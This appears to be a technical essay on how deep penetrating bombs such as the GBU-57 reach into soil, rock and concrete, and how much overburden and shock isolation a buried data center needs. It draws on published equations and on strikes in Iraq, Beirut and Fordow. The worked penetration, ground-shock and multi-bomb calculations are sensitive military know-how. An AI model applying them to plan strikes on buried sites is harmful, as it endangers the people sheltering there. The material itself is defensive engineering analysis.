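S was originally a weak point because it could only be found by firing a penetrator into the material and working backward. For rock, Young now calculates it from the crushing strength of an intact sample, in megapascals (MPa), and a quality score, Q, that runs from 0.1 for badly broken rock to 1 for rock with no cracks.

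S = 2.7 × (strength × Q)^−0.3

The rock-quality score, Q, depends on judgment, and two geologists can disagree about it enough to outweigh every other error. Young puts the error in the penetrability index, S, for rock at 20 percent when the survey is very good and at 100 percent when Q is mostly a guess. For concrete, the combined error is about 15 to 20 percent.

Young's equation, which is fitted to test data, assumes that the bomb stays intact and follows a fairly straight path, so it cannot predict when the bomb's case will break. It covers speeds up to about 1,220 meters per second, and its results are doubtful when the bomb penetrates less than three times its own diameter. It does not apply to steel armor. Young also had few tests in concrete stronger than about 124 MPa, and some modern protective concretes are at least that strong.

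The National Research Council reports that Young's equation and another by the Sandia researcher Michael Forrestal both agreed well with large tests in two kinds of volcanic rock in Nevada. For concrete, however, *Prediction of Concrete Penetration Using Forrestal's Formula*, a Norwegian study, notes that the many published formulas give different results and that each holds only over a limited range.

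### A derivation from first principles

Young's equation is fitted to old tests, so a new bomb design might conceivably go deeper than it predicts. Gsponer instead asked how deep an ideal penetrator could go.

The ideal penetrator is perfectly strong. It drives a shock wave ahead of it, which squeezes the material to four times its normal density. Conservation of momentum then gives the energy in each layer of squeezed material, and the material gives way wherever that energy exceeds its crushing strength. Gsponer assumes that the broken material simply vanishes and that the sides of the bomb feel no friction. Adding up the energy lost along the way gives:

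D = L × (ρp/ρt) × √(ρt/2Y) × (V − Vmin)

L is the penetrator's length, ρp and ρt are the densities of the penetrator and the target, and Y is the target's strength. Vmin is the speed below which the ideal penetrator stops, about 100 meters per second in concrete.

For a solid rod, length times density equals weight per unit of frontal area, so the two equations have much the same form. In both, depth increases linearly with speed above a threshold. But doubling the weight per unit of frontal area doubles the depth in Gsponer's formula and adds only about 60 percent in Young's. The target's strength also affects depth less in Young's formula.

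The idealizations all overestimate depth, so the result is an upper limit. In four sets of concrete tests, this limit was 1.5 to 2.8 times the measured depth. Most of the gap comes from energy that any real bomb must use for other things, such as moving debris. Gsponer concludes that, for a given length, density and speed, no conceivable improvement in penetrator technology could increase depth by more than a factor of about 1.5. The model is crude because it assumes that the bomb vaporizes rock, when a real bomb crushes it. But a defender mainly needs to know whether a secret design could go ten times deeper than the tests suggest, and the argument that it could not is convincing.

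A longer or denser bomb could still go deeper. Gsponer estimates that getting through 30 meters of concrete would take a penetrator nearly 8 meters long, made of a metal about twice as dense as steel.

### A worked example

Suppose an owner wants to know how far a bomb like the GBU-57 would get into the ground above a data hall. The bomb weighs about 12,300 kg, and Air & Space Forces Magazine lists a diameter of 31.5 inches, or 0.80 meters. The cross-section is then 0.50 square meters, and m/A is about 24,500 kg per square meter. Raised to the power 0.7, this becomes about 1,180. With N at 1 and an impact speed of 500 meters per second, the equation gives:

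D = 0.000018 × S × 1 × 1,180 × 469.5 ≈ 10 × S

The depth in meters is ten times the material's S. The bomb's actual impact speed is secret. The National Research Council treats 500 meters per second as a reasonable maximum for a heavy bomb dropped from high altitude. The energy given in Scientific American implies about 370 meters per second, so the table shows both speeds.

| Material | S | Depth at 370 m/s | Depth at 500 m/s |
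|---|---|---|---|
| Silty clay | 8 | 58 m | 80 m |
| Weak rock | 1.3 | 9.4 m | 13 m |
| Medium-strength rock | 0.76 | 5.5 m | 7.6 m |
| Strong concrete (70 MPa) | 0.59 | 4.2 m | 5.9 m |

The S values for clay and rock come from the National Research Council. The medium-strength rock would have a crushing strength of about 76 MPa and few cracks. The concrete is at least a year old, several meters thick and 1.5 percent steel by volume. The bomb falls straight down, stays whole and passes through the same material all the way.

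These depths agree with published calculations. For a much lighter bomb with almost the same weight per unit of area, the National Research Council calculated 79 meters in silty clay, 12.8 in weak rock and 7.5 in medium-strength rock. For the GBU-57, NPR's Geoff Brumfiel calculated up to 80 meters in clay and 7.9 in rock in the Michigan Public article. But these calculations and the table all use Young's equation, so the agreement only confirms the arithmetic. Gsponer's simplified formula for concrete, derived from the ideal model and scaled down to match tests, provides a better check. It gives 6.2 meters at 500 meters per second, close to the 5.9 in the table.

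An owner should leave a margin beyond the expected penetration depth. The National Research Council mentions tests in which penetrators went up to 50 percent deeper into rock than expected, and the error can reach a factor of two if the survey is poor. In medium-strength rock, a cautious designer would therefore allow about 15 meters for a single bomb, not counting any allowance for the explosion.

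### Where 200 feet comes from

News reports usually say the GBU-57 can penetrate 200 feet (61 meters). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes this as the depth "below the surface," and Space War quotes the US military's phrase "up to 200 feet underground," but neither specifies the material. Scientific American cites a 2012 Congressional Research Service briefing for a depth of 200 feet in concrete or bedrock with a strength of 5,000 pounds per square inch (about 34 MPa). Forecast International's *With GBU-57s, U.S. Finally Deploys Weapon* (2025) gives 200 feet of reinforced concrete or 130 feet of rock.

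A depth of 61 meters is plausible for soil. At an impact speed of 500 meters per second, it requires an S of about 6, which is typical of sand or stiff clay. At 370 meters per second, it requires an S of about 8.5, the value for ordinary soil fill.

The 61-meter figure can't be right for hard rock. Young writes that a material with an S above 3.5 is probably better described as hard soil, so even the softest rock would stop the bomb within about 35 meters. Rock with a strength of 34 MPa and hardly any cracks would stop it in just under 10 meters, and the same rock in the worst condition on Young's scale would stop it in about 19. To go 61 meters into medium-strength rock, the bomb would have to hit at about 3,800 meters per second, eleven times the speed of sound, without breaking up. Forecast International's figure of 130 feet (40 meters) of rock is also too deep, though by less.

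The blogger Schiff reached the same conclusion in *Nuclear Bunker Busters* with a different and much older equation. Schiff also points out that two other widely quoted depths, 18 meters in 34 MPa concrete and 2.4 meters in 69 MPa concrete, can't both be right. Doubling the concrete's strength would halve the depth in Schiff's equation and cut it by about a fifth in Young's, but the quoted depths differ by a factor of more than seven.

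The US government has done little to clarify how deep the Massive Ordnance Penetrator goes. The U.S. Air Force's 2015 fact sheet, *Massive Ordnance Penetrator*, gives no depth. Maclean reported in 2012 that an Air Force general, Scott Vander Hamm, had described the bomb as a weapon for solid granite and for concrete of 20,000 pounds per square inch. His description covers what the bomb can hit and survive, and it is as consistent with a depth of 5 or 6 meters as with any other. The soil figure has little bearing on a well-sited bunker, because an owner would be expected to put a hardened target under hard rock or concrete, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Earth-Penetrating Weapons* notes.

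### Published figures by weapon

The table keeps claims apart from calculations. None of the claims comes with published test data.

| Weapon | Depth | Material | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLU-109 (2,000 lb class) | 1.2–1.8 m | Reinforced concrete, strength not given | Widely quoted claim |
| BLU-113 (5,000 lb class) | 7 m | Concrete, strength not given | Claim quoted by Gsponer |
| BLU-113 | 30 m | Earth, type not given | Claim quoted by Gsponer |
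| BLU-113 (original 1991 version) | 5.9 m | Concrete | Gsponer's calculation |
| GBU-72 (5,000 lb class) | No official figure | n/a | n/a |
| GBU-57 (30,000 lb class) | 61 m | None named | Claim in Space War, The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| GBU-57 | 61 m | Concrete or bedrock, 34 MPa | Claim in Scientific American |
| GBU-57 | 61 m | Reinforced concrete | Claim in Forecast International |
| GBU-57 | 40 m | Rock, type not given | Claim in Forecast International |
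| GBU-57 | 18 m | Concrete, 34 MPa | Claim quoted by Schiff |
| GBU-57 | 2.4 m | Concrete, 69 MPa | Claim quoted by Schiff |
| GBU-57 | 80 m | Silty clay | Michigan Public's calculation |
| GBU-57 | 7.9 m | Medium-strength rock | Michigan Public's calculation |
| GBU-57 | Under 20 m | Typical rock | Schiff's estimate |

The figures for the smaller bombs are more believable. Young's equation gives a penetration depth of about 1.9 meters in ordinary concrete for a BLU-109 at 300 meters per second, and 6.8 meters for the 5,000 lb BLU-113 at 500 meters per second. The claim that the BLU-113 penetrates 30 meters of earth would fit dry, cemented desert soil. The bomb should go much deeper in softer ground, so an owner who builds in clay shouldn't rely on the 30-meter figure.

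The GBU-72 probably penetrates about as deep as the BLU-113 because the two weigh about the same. It would go much deeper only if it were much narrower or faster.

South Korea first displayed its Hyunmoo-5 ballistic missile in 2024. Press reports say it carries a warhead of about 8 metric tons and can destroy bunkers 100 meters down or more, but they don't specify the material above the bunker or provide test data. A ballistic missile can hit much faster than a bomb, and higher speed increases penetration until the case fails. At 1,220 meters per second, the top of Young's range, a warhead with the GBU-57's weight per unit of cross-sectional area would go about 19 meters into medium-strength rock if it survived. Penetrating 100 meters is plausible in soil, but in rock that figure could only describe how far down the shock might do damage.

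The United States is also planning a successor to the GBU-57, the Next Generation Penetrator, but it is too early for a meaningful estimate of how deep it will go. The Air Force asked in 2024 for a warhead of 22,000 lb or less, lighter than the present bomb. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency intends to use damage data from the 2025 strikes on Iran to design follow-on weapons, according to The War Zone's *GBU-57 Massive Ordnance Penetrator’s Results From Iran Strike Will Inform Its Future*.

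### Materials and layers that resist penetration

In Young's equation, quadrupling the strength of concrete from 35 to 140 MPa cuts the GBU-57's penetration by only a third, from 7.2 meters to 4.8, and most of the tests did not reach the upper end of that strength range. Raising the steel reinforcement from 1 to 2 percent of the volume reduces the depth by another tenth. The equation probably underestimates the protection that very strong concrete gives, because it assumes that the bomb survives. A harder surface decelerates the bomb more violently and may crack its case or ruin its fuze.

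Steel fibers mixed into the concrete have a modest effect on penetration depth, but they hold cracked concrete together, so a hit leaves a smaller crater and throws less spall from the inner face. This matters most for a roof that must withstand a second bomb.

Boulders can protect a site by deflecting a bomb. A bomb that strikes the side of a large, hard rock is pushed sideways, and it may turn, bend or break. Young gives a field of boulders with air between them an S of 2 to 3, so a bomb that stayed on a straight path would go about three times as far through it as through concrete. Jeanloz notes that fractures and gaps in natural rock can also deflect a bomb, and can disperse its blast. But cracks make rock easier to penetrate as well. By Young's formula, the GBU-57 would go about 6 meters into massive granite with a strength of 150 MPa, and nearly 10 meters into the same granite if it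 were highly fractured. An owner choosing a mountain should pay for test drilling to find out how fractured the rock is.

A sloping surface works similarly to boulders. If a bomb arrives 30 degrees off the perpendicular, its depth measured straight in from the surface falls by only 13 percent. The uneven force on its nose hinders it more, and at shallow angles the bomb may skid or bounce off. A designer can slope a slab but can't control the direction the bomb comes from.

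Burster slabs combine several of these effects. Young's method for layered ground, which subtracts the speed a bomb loses in each layer, gives estimates for the command bunker described earlier, which has 13 meters of soil, crushed rock and concrete above the room. If the concrete has ordinary strength, a BLU-109 that hits at 300 meters per second stops at the second burster slab, 4 meters above the roof. At 500 meters per second, it gets about a meter into the 2-meter roof, where its explosion would probably break through the rest. A 5,000 lb or 30,000 lb penetrator that hits at that speed enters the room at more than 250 meters per second.

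Against the heavier bombs, then, the slabs have to break the weapon, turn it or set it off early, because they cannot slow it enough to save the room. Setting it off early has become harder. Scientific American describes a fuze for the GBU-57 that counts layers and detects the empty space of a room before it fires. How well it works against a realistic bunker is less clear. *Massive Ordnance Penetrator Modification*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes tests against "low-fidelity" targets and delays in building better ones. The Air Force ran two more full-scale tests in 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

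### Several bombs on one spot

An attacker can try to reach deeper by dropping several bombs on the same spot. Before the strikes on Iran, Michigan Public reported that munitions experts had told NPR a second bomb would have to drop into essentially the same hole as the first. The shaft that a GBU-57 leaves is less than a meter wide, while satellite-guided bombs typically land within a few meters of the aim point, so hitting the shaft takes unusually good guidance or some luck.

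A second bomb that narrowly misses the first one's shaft can still help the attacker, because the first explosion breaks up rock well beyond the shaft. Young gives loose rubble an S of 2 to 4, against 0.76 for the medium-strength rock in the example, so the next bomb would pass through the broken zone three to five times as easily. But rubble also falls back into the hole and can push a bomb off course, and the second bomb may take a different path underground even if it enters at the same point, so the gain per bomb is hard to predict. American planners evidently thought it worthwhile, since they sent six bombs down each of two holes at Fordow.

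A cautious designer would assume that every accurate bomb starts where the previous one stopped, and for each hit the site must survive would add cover equal to the full depth that one bomb can penetrate. In soil or concrete this soon becomes impractical. For rooms mined into a mountain it may only mean a longer tunnel, and Jeanloz summed up the 2005 study similarly, saying "it's cheaper and easier for someone to dig deeper" than to penetrate that far.

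## How far the explosion reaches below the bomb, and how much cover is needed

A penetrator explodes where it stops, and the shock continues into the ground below. A buried hall therefore needs enough cover for the bomb's path plus the distance over which the shock can still wreck the room. For a GBU-57 in sound rock, the calculations below give about 8 meters for the path and 25 meters for the shock.

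### Why a buried charge does more damage

An explosion on the surface loses most of its energy to the air. Burying the charge deeper makes the ground above it hold the hot gases in for longer, so more of the energy goes into the soil or rock. Past a certain depth, going deeper no longer increases that energy, and engineers call the charge fully coupled. The coupling factor is the strength of the ground shock from a shallow explosion divided by the strength from a fully coupled one.

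In *Ground Shock from Penetrating Conventional Weapons*, Drake and Little analyzed more than a hundred explosions in soil to update the US Army's design manual, TM 5-855-1. They recommend a coupling factor of 0.14 for a bomb that explodes in contact with the surface, so burying the same bomb makes the ground shock about seven times stronger.

Later Army tests suggest that the difference is smaller. Shelton, Ehrgott and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental and Numerical Investigation of the Ground Shock Coupling Factor*, set off 2.27 kg balls of plastic explosive at different heights and depths in a pit of sand. At a distance of 0.61 meters, a charge resting on the surface produced about two-thirds as much stress as one buried 0.76 meters down, which served as the fully coupled case. At 1.22 meters, it produced about one-fifth as much. The results varied widely, and two shots at the same shallow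 depth gave peak stresses of 1.46 and 0.57 megapascals (MPa) at the same distance. Shelton and colleagues conclude that the manual's curve is a lower bound. An attacker can use it for a cautious estimate of damage, but a designer who relies on it may build too weak a roof.

The 0.76-meter depth scales with the cube root of the charge weight, to 3.6 meters for the 250 kg of explosive in a BLU-109 and about 8 meters for a GBU-57. Both bombs can get roughly that deep in medium-strength rock, so a defender should assume full coupling. Penetrating beyond that depth brings the explosion closer to the target, as Gsponer points out, but does not extend its reach below the bomb.

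A burster slab that fails to break the bomb still helps if it stops the bomb near the surface, because much of the blast then escapes upward. The slab has to extend well beyond the bunker's walls, because a bomb that comes down through the soil alongside can explode next to a wall or below floor level.

### How the shock weakens with distance

Engineers usually measure ground shock by peak particle velocity, the highest speed at which the ground itself moves as the wave passes. The wave travels far faster, at several kilometers per second in hard rock. Converted to metric units, Drake and Little's equation for soil is:

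V = 48.8 × f × (2.52 × R/W^(1/3))^(−n)

- V is the peak particle velocity in meters per second.
- f is the coupling factor, which is 1 for a fully coupled charge.
- R is the distance from the explosion in meters.
- W is the weight of explosive in kilograms.
- n describes how quickly the ground absorbs the shock. It is 3 to 3.25 for loose dry sand, 2.75 for dry sand or ordinary backfill, 2.5 for dense sand and 1.5 for heavy saturated clay.

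The value of n depends mostly on how much air the soil contains. The wave loses energy as it crushes the air-filled gaps between grains, and saturated clay has almost none of these gaps.

Drake and Little give no values for rock. Zhou (2002), in *Dynamic Response and Tunnel Damage from Explosion Loading*, uses a similar equation for charges packed tightly into rock:

V = H × (R/W^(1/3))^(−n)

For good rock, H is 5 meters per second and n is 1.5. For fair rock they are 4 and 1.8, and for poor rock 3 and 2.3. These values of n apply up to a scaled distance of 6, which covers every case here. Olson, Fogelson and colleagues recorded blasting inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado and found that cube-root scaling fitted the data better than the square-root scaling that had worked in quarries and other mines (*Ground Vibrations from Tunnel Blasting in Granite*).

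The table applies both equations to a fully coupled GBU-57 with 2,600 kg of explosive, treated as TNT. An explosive 50 percent more powerful would increase the distances by only about 14 percent.

| Distance from the explosion | Dry backfill | Saturated clay | Good rock | Poor rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 9.2 m/s | 20 m/s | 8.1 m/s | 6.2 m/s |
| 20 m | 1.4 m/s | 7.0 m/s | 2.9 m/s | 1.3 m/s |
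| 40 m | 0.2 m/s | 2.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 0.3 m/s |

The pressure on a buried wall differs between soils even more than the velocity does. The stress in the wave is the ground's density times the wave speed times the particle velocity, and waves travel at least five times faster in saturated clay than in dry backfill. At 20 meters, the stress is about 0.7 MPa in the backfill and 25 MPa in the clay. A penetrator also goes very deep in clay, so a wet clay site is about the worst place to bury a data center.

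Although good rock transmits shock better than poor rock, an owner should still prefer it because it stops the bomb sooner and holds together better around a tunnel.

### How a tunnel fails

The shock compresses the rock as it arrives. The air in the tunnel offers almost no resistance, so the wave reflects off the tunnel wall as tension, which pulls on the rock. Rock is weak in tension. The hard rock at a test site that Zhou describes could bear 200 to 250 MPa of compression but only 12.5 to 17.5 MPa of tension. Where the tension exceeds the rock's strength, a slab breaks off and flies into the tunnel as spall.

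A simple formula in Zhou's presentation gives the slab's speed:

spall speed = 2V − T/(ρc)

T is the rock's tensile strength under a sudden load, ρ is its density, and c is the speed of the wave. For strong, unbroken rock, T/(ρc) is about 1.5 meters per second, so spall begins when V passes 0.74 meters per second. At a V of 4 meters per second, the slab leaves the roof at about 6.5 meters per second. Existing cracks have almost no tensile strength, so loose blocks can fall at lower values of V than the formula implies.

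Much of the evidence on tunnel damage comes from American tests between 1948 and 1953. Merritt reports in *Nuclear Weapons Effects and Results of Previous Tests* that crews buried charges of up to 145 metric tons above tunnels in granite, limestone and sandstone. Many of the tunnels were 1.8 meters across and lay under charges of about 1,160 kg, a little under half the explosive in a GBU-57. The largest tunnel was 9 meters across.

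In the sandstone, scattered pieces of rock began to fall when the shock moved the rock at 0.9 to 1.8 meters per second. Parts of the tunnel failed at about 4 meters per second, and the failure became general at about 12. Even closer to the explosion, rubble filled the tunnel completely. In a calculation from Zhou's presentation, the wave splits off one thick slab of rock at the lowest level of shock, four thinner ones at the next and eleven at the highest.

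Zhou also reproduces thresholds compiled by Dowding in 1984 and by Li and Huang in 1994.

| Damage to an unlined tunnel | Sandstone tests, 1948–53 | Dowding | Li and Huang, hard rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose rock falls, or slight cracking | n/a | 0.3 m/s | 0.5–0.7 m/s |
| Intermittent failure, or partial collapse | 0.9–1.8 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 0.8–1.1 m/s |
| Local failure, or large collapse | 4 m/s | 3.6 m/s | 1.5–2.1 m/s |
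| General failure | 12 m/s | n/a | n/a |

Li and Huang's figures for serious damage are about half as large as the others. The categories don't match exactly, and Zhou complains that "damage" has no agreed definition.

Later tests with nuclear explosions in Nevada support the higher figures. Merritt reports that unlined tunnels in tuff, a soft volcanic rock, suffered light damage at a stress of 17 MPa, moderate damage at 28 and very heavy damage at 55. With the density and wave speed Merritt gives for the tuff, those stresses correspond to about 3.4, 5.7 and 11 meters per second. Moderate damage began at about the stress that crushes the tuff, 21 to 28 MPa.

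In Zhou's own tests, a joint project by Singapore and Sweden, the team set off 10 metric tons of TNT in an underground chamber, with about 13 meters of hard rock between it and a second tunnel. The second tunnel's wall moved at 0.9 to 1.7 meters per second, but the tunnel showed no visible damage and its lights still worked. The charge was four times the explosive in a GBU-57, but it stood in a large chamber, where the surrounding air absorbed most of the shock. With the same charge packed into the rock, the equation gives 10.8 meters per second, so the test does not show that a hall could sit 13 meters below that bomb.

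### Bolts, liners and packing

Rock bolts are steel rods that fasten the rock near the tunnel surface to sound rock farther in. Builders usually add shotcrete, which is concrete sprayed onto the wall, often with steel fibers mixed in. The Swedish armed forces require "dynamic" bolts in all their rock facilities. These have a smooth section that can stretch, so a sudden jolt is less likely to snap them. Zhou concludes that bolts and fiber-reinforced shotcrete are enough for shocks of 2 to 4 meters per second in sound rock.

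Closely spaced bolts can help a tunnel withstand much stronger shocks. In a 1966 nuclear test in Nevada granite, a tunnel 4.9 meters across showed no sign of damage after a stress of about 150 MPa, which moved the rock at roughly 10 meters per second. Its bolts were 4.9 meters long and only 0.6 meters apart, and crews had tightened each to a force of 27 metric tons. Two layers of chain-link mesh covered the rock between them. The wave traveled along the length of the tunnel, which is less damaging to the walls than the shock from a bomb overhead.

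A liner is a shell of steel or concrete inside the tunnel. It keeps loose rock off people and equipment, and a strong enough one also resists the ground closing in. According to Dowding's figures, lined tunnels crack at 1 meter per second, fail locally at 7.4 and fail completely at 40.

The strongest designs fill a gap between the liner and the rock with a crushable material. In the 1966 test, engineers surrounded concrete and steel cylinders with 1.2 meters of foamed cement. The foam crushes at a nearly constant pressure, so the load on the liner hardly rises as the rock moves inward until the foam is fully crushed. Some cylinders survived 200 to 400 MPa.

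Gsponer writes that the best underground structures fail only when the rock itself fails, which for a one-megaton nuclear explosion happens within 150 to 250 meters. Scaling by the cube root of the explosive yield gives about 2 to 3.5 meters for a GBU-57. A few small, very expensive rooms might therefore survive almost directly under the bomb. Designers can't count on this for a data hall, because the concrete cylinders in the 1966 test had an inside diameter of only about 2 meters, and a wider roof crosses more cracks and has to hold up larger loose blocks.

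### What servers can survive

Equipment may fail at shocks that leave the tunnel intact. Makers commonly rate running rack servers for about 6 g (six times the acceleration of gravity) for 11 milliseconds, and hard disks for several tens of g for 2 milliseconds. The server rating corresponds to a sudden speed change of about 0.4 meters per second. Racks bolted to the floor could therefore fail at less than half the shock that starts to damage fresh rock.

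A single g figure is a poor guide, because what a machine survives also depends on the direction, duration and frequency of the shock. A very short jolt of hundreds of g may do less harm than a longer one of 10 g. A U.S. Army Corps of Engineers manual on shock protection describes tests of telephone equipment, which resembles a data center in having racks, batteries and inverters. The loosely held parts failed first:

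- At half the planned test level, cabinet doors swung open and a plug-in module came out of its connector.
- At the full level, a fuse holder and a voltmeter panel fell off.
- At twice the full level, a power supply fell out of its rack and a loose capacitor short-circuited an inverter.

The battery rack survived twice the planned vertical shock. Brackets, latches and restraint bars fixed most of the other problems. By the manual's estimate, the main frames could have taken about three times the planned shock, so cheap metal brackets could add a lot of protection to a data center.

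AI racks are heavier than ordinary server racks and have coolant pipes. Tech Briefs describes rugged racks that withstand 20 to 25 g or more with up to 450 kg of equipment, but a fully loaded AI rack can weigh three times that. Published blast-shock limits are hard to find for liquid-cooled racks, their pipe couplings or large transformers. An owner would have to test samples on a shock machine, with the coolant flowing and the servers running.

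Shock mounts put springs between the equipment and the building. Jacobsen, Agbabian and colleagues (1966), in *Study of Shock Isolation for Hardened Structures*, describe coil springs, pendulums, and air and liquid springs, under single machines, whole floors or entire buildings. If the floor suddenly starts to move at speed V, two formulas describe equipment on a spring that bounces f times a second:

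peak acceleration = 2πf × V

movement relative to the floor = V / (2πf)

A softer spring lowers the acceleration but lets the equipment move farther. In Jacobsen and colleagues' example, a shock of about 1 meter per second on a 10 Hz mount produces 6.5 g and 1.7 cm of movement. At 2 meters per second, a 4 Hz mount would keep a rack to about 5 g if it had room to move 8 cm each way. Every pipe, power cable and fiber that reaches the rack needs enough slack for that movement. Dampers, like a car's shock absorbers, keep the rack from bouncing for long, but heavy damping can transmit more of the initial jolt.

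People are harder to protect than racks. Jacobsen and colleagues recommend limits of 0.75 g upward and 0.5 g sideways to keep a standing person from falling. To meet the upward limit at 2 meters per second, a floor would have to move more than half a meter on its springs. Mounting the racks separately and keeping staff elsewhere during an attack is more practical.

### Cover for each weapon

The table adds the depth the bomb reaches to the distance at which the shock falls to 2 meters per second. At that level, bolts and fiber-reinforced shotcrete should hold a tunnel in sound rock, and spring-mounted racks should keep working. In dry backfill, 2 meters per second corresponds to a pressure of about 1 MPa, or 100 metric tons per square meter. A heavily reinforced concrete roof about 2 meters thick can carry that load over a moderate span.

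The lower figure in each range is this direct estimate. The higher figure for rock is based on twice the penetration depth, to allow for a poor survey, and a lower acceptable shock of 1 meter per second. The higher figure for soil is based on the same shock limit and slightly softer ground.

| Weapon class | Explosive assumed | Penetration + shock distance in sound rock | Cover in sound rock | Cover in dry, compacted soil |
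|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way attack drone | 90 kg, on contact | 0 + 6 m | 6–9 m | 5–6 m |
| Ballistic missile | 1,000 kg, on contact | 0 + 13 m | 13–21 m | 11–14 m |
| 2,000 lb general-purpose bomb | 430 kg | 2 + 14 m | 16–25 m | 26–33 m |
| 2,000 lb penetrator | 250 kg | 4 + 12 m | 15–26 m | 45–57 m |
| 5,000 lb penetrator | 500 kg | 7 + 15 m | 22–38 m | 85–105 m |
| 30,000 lb penetrator | 2,600 kg | 8 + 25 m | 33–55 m | 95–120 m |

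All these figures are for one hit. The penetration depths come from Young's equation, assuming medium-strength rock and impact speeds of 500 meters per second for penetrators and 300 meters per second for the general-purpose bomb. The shock distances use the equations for good rock and dry backfill. The drone and missile rows assume a coupling factor of 0.6, near the top of the range in the Army's sand tests for a charge resting on the surface. A missile with a hardened warhead would penetrate the ground before exploding, so protecting against it would take much more cover. The charge in the GBU-72 is secret, so 500 kg is an intentionally high guess.

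In rock, most of the cover is needed to absorb the explosion, while in soil most of it is needed to stop the bomb. Builders are unlikely to pile 85 meters of soil on a cut-and-cover bunker, so one that has to resist heavy penetrators depends on its burster slabs. Soil alone is practical against drones and against missiles that explode on contact. A reinforced concrete roof 1.6 meters thick also protects against a drone, because its steel holds cracked concrete in place.

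The way the racks are mounted affects the required cover almost as much as the rock does. If the racks stood directly on the floor and could take only 0.4 meters per second, the estimated cover needed against a GBU-57 in sound rock would rise from 33 meters to about 80. Spring mounts may therefore reduce the required overburden by nearly 50 meters, and they may be the only way to make up the difference in an existing mine that is too shallow.

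Adding 15 meters of cover for each further GBU-57 that hits the same spot in medium-strength rock is safer than adding the calculated 8. Rock within about 14 meters of the charge moves at 5 meters per second or more, and Swedish data in Zhou's presentation link that speed to thorough fragmentation. Deep rock has little room to move, though, so it would probably crack rather than turn into loose rubble. Six bombs in one hole, as at Fordow, would call for roughly 70 to 110 meters of cover.

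### Joints, faults and weak layers

The table treats rock as uniform, but real rock contains joints (natural cracks), faults (cracks along which the rock has slipped) and weak layers. A shock too weak to damage solid rock can still shift the blocks between them. After the 1966 test, Merritt found places where small blocks had dropped from a tunnel roof along joints.

Movement along a weak layer also reaches farther than other damage. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* reports that nuclear tests disturbed bedding planes, the boundaries between rock layers, at more than three and a half times the distance at which they permanently weakened the rock. If the same ratio holds for a bomb, one part of a hall's floor could still shift against another even if the hall is well outside the broken zone.

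A small shift in the rock can stop a data center by breaking a pipe or cable that crosses it. In one Nevada test, movement on a fault sheared the instrument cables. Designers can keep halls away from known faults, and where a tunnel has to cross one, they can leave slack in the cables and put flexible joints in the coolant pipes. They can also bolt loose blocks in the roof to the rock behind them.

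Extra cover is a less reliable remedy, because a fault may run from the surface down to the hall. If the fault contains soft clay or crushed rock, a bomb that lands on it may also go deeper than the table shows. Test drilling has to cover the whole hall, because one good core sample is weak evidence of the rock quality 50 meters away.

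## What attacks on buried sites have shown

The figures given so far for protective cover come from equations and test explosions. Attacks on real bunkers provide a rougher check on them, because attackers keep their damage reports secret and defenders seldom let anyone inside. The cases since 1991 in which bombs had to go through a roof agree with the figures fairly well. At the deepest sites, attackers avoided the rock and aimed at the openings.

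### Iraq, 1991

Iraq kept much of its air force in concrete hangars. The US Air Force's postwar survey counted 594 hangars and estimated that coalition bombs destroyed or badly damaged 375, mostly with laser-guided 2,000 lb penetrators. Designs varied, but such shelters typically have a concrete roof about a meter thick, and the 2,000 lb BLU-109 can go through nearly twice that. The evidence of damage came from cockpit video, holes in roofs, and doors blown outward. The survey's figure of 141 aircraft destroyed inside is less certain, because a hole in a roof doesn't show what was under it.

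On February 13, 1991, two bombs of this type hit the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad and killed more than 400 civilians. American officials said they had taken the shelter for a military command bunker, and Iraq said it sheltered only civilians. Nobody disputes the physical damage, because reporters walked through the building that day and Iraq later kept it as a memorial.

Press accounts usually describe the roof as about 3 meters of reinforced concrete. A BLU-109 that hits at 300 meters per second should stop about 1.9 meters into it. By the rule for charges lying on a slab, 250 kg of explosive would then break through another 1.3 meters or so, for a total of 3.2 meters. One bomb should therefore have been just enough to open the roof. In the usual account, the first bomb did so and the second fell through the hole. The reported thickness is approximate, so the close match is partly luck.

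The United States built the 5,000 lb GBU-28 for bunkers that the BLU-109 could not reach. Engineers assembled it in a few weeks, using surplus howitzer barrels as cases. On the last night of the war, F-111 aircraft dropped two on a bunker at Taji, north of Baghdad. One missed. The other hit, and the crew took smoke from the entrance as a sign that the bomb had exploded inside. Without a published depth or a survey of the rooms, it is hard to tell from this strike how much cover would have been enough.

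### Beirut, 2024

On September 27, 2024, Israeli jets destroyed Hezbollah's headquarters under apartment buildings in southern Beirut and killed the group's leader, Hassan Nasrallah. Press reports most often put the rooms about 18 meters down and the number of bombs at about 80. Video of the jets taking off showed 2,000 lb bombs, some of which appeared to be BLU-109s. Stopping a single BLU-109 would take an estimated 45 to 57 meters of dry, compacted soil. The destruction of the headquarters fits that estimate but is weak evidence for it, because that many bombs would probably have wrecked a deeper bunker too.

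Accounts differ on whether Nasrallah died from the blast or from suffocation. If he suffocated, part of the bunker held while its air supply failed, which would make the strike partly a case of functional defeat.

### How the United States attacked Fordow

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom. Its halls held centrifuges, tall machines that enrich uranium by spinning it very fast. Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025) puts the plant some 300 feet (90 meters) underground, and CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* puts it at 80 meters or more. By the estimates in the previous section, one GBU-57 threatens a hall under 33 to 55 meters of sound rock, and six in the same hole threaten one under 70 to 110 meters. Even six bombs on one spot might therefore have failed to damage Fordow's halls by going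 straight through the rock.

On June 22, 2025, B-2 bombers dropped 12 GBU-57s on Fordow and two on Natanz, according to PBS's *Pentagon lays out details about military tactics used in U.S. strikes*. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the plan four days later, in a briefing transcribed in Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman* (2025). The aim points were two ventilation shafts, which Iran had covered with concrete in the preceding days. Six bombs went to each:

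- The first knocked off the concrete cap.
- The next four flew down the open shaft at more than 1,000 feet (305 meters) per second and exploded in the facility.
- The sixth was a spare, in case an earlier bomb or aircraft failed.

Each bomb had its own impact angle, heading and fuze delay. Caine said air pressure and blast moving through the open tunnels did most of the damage.

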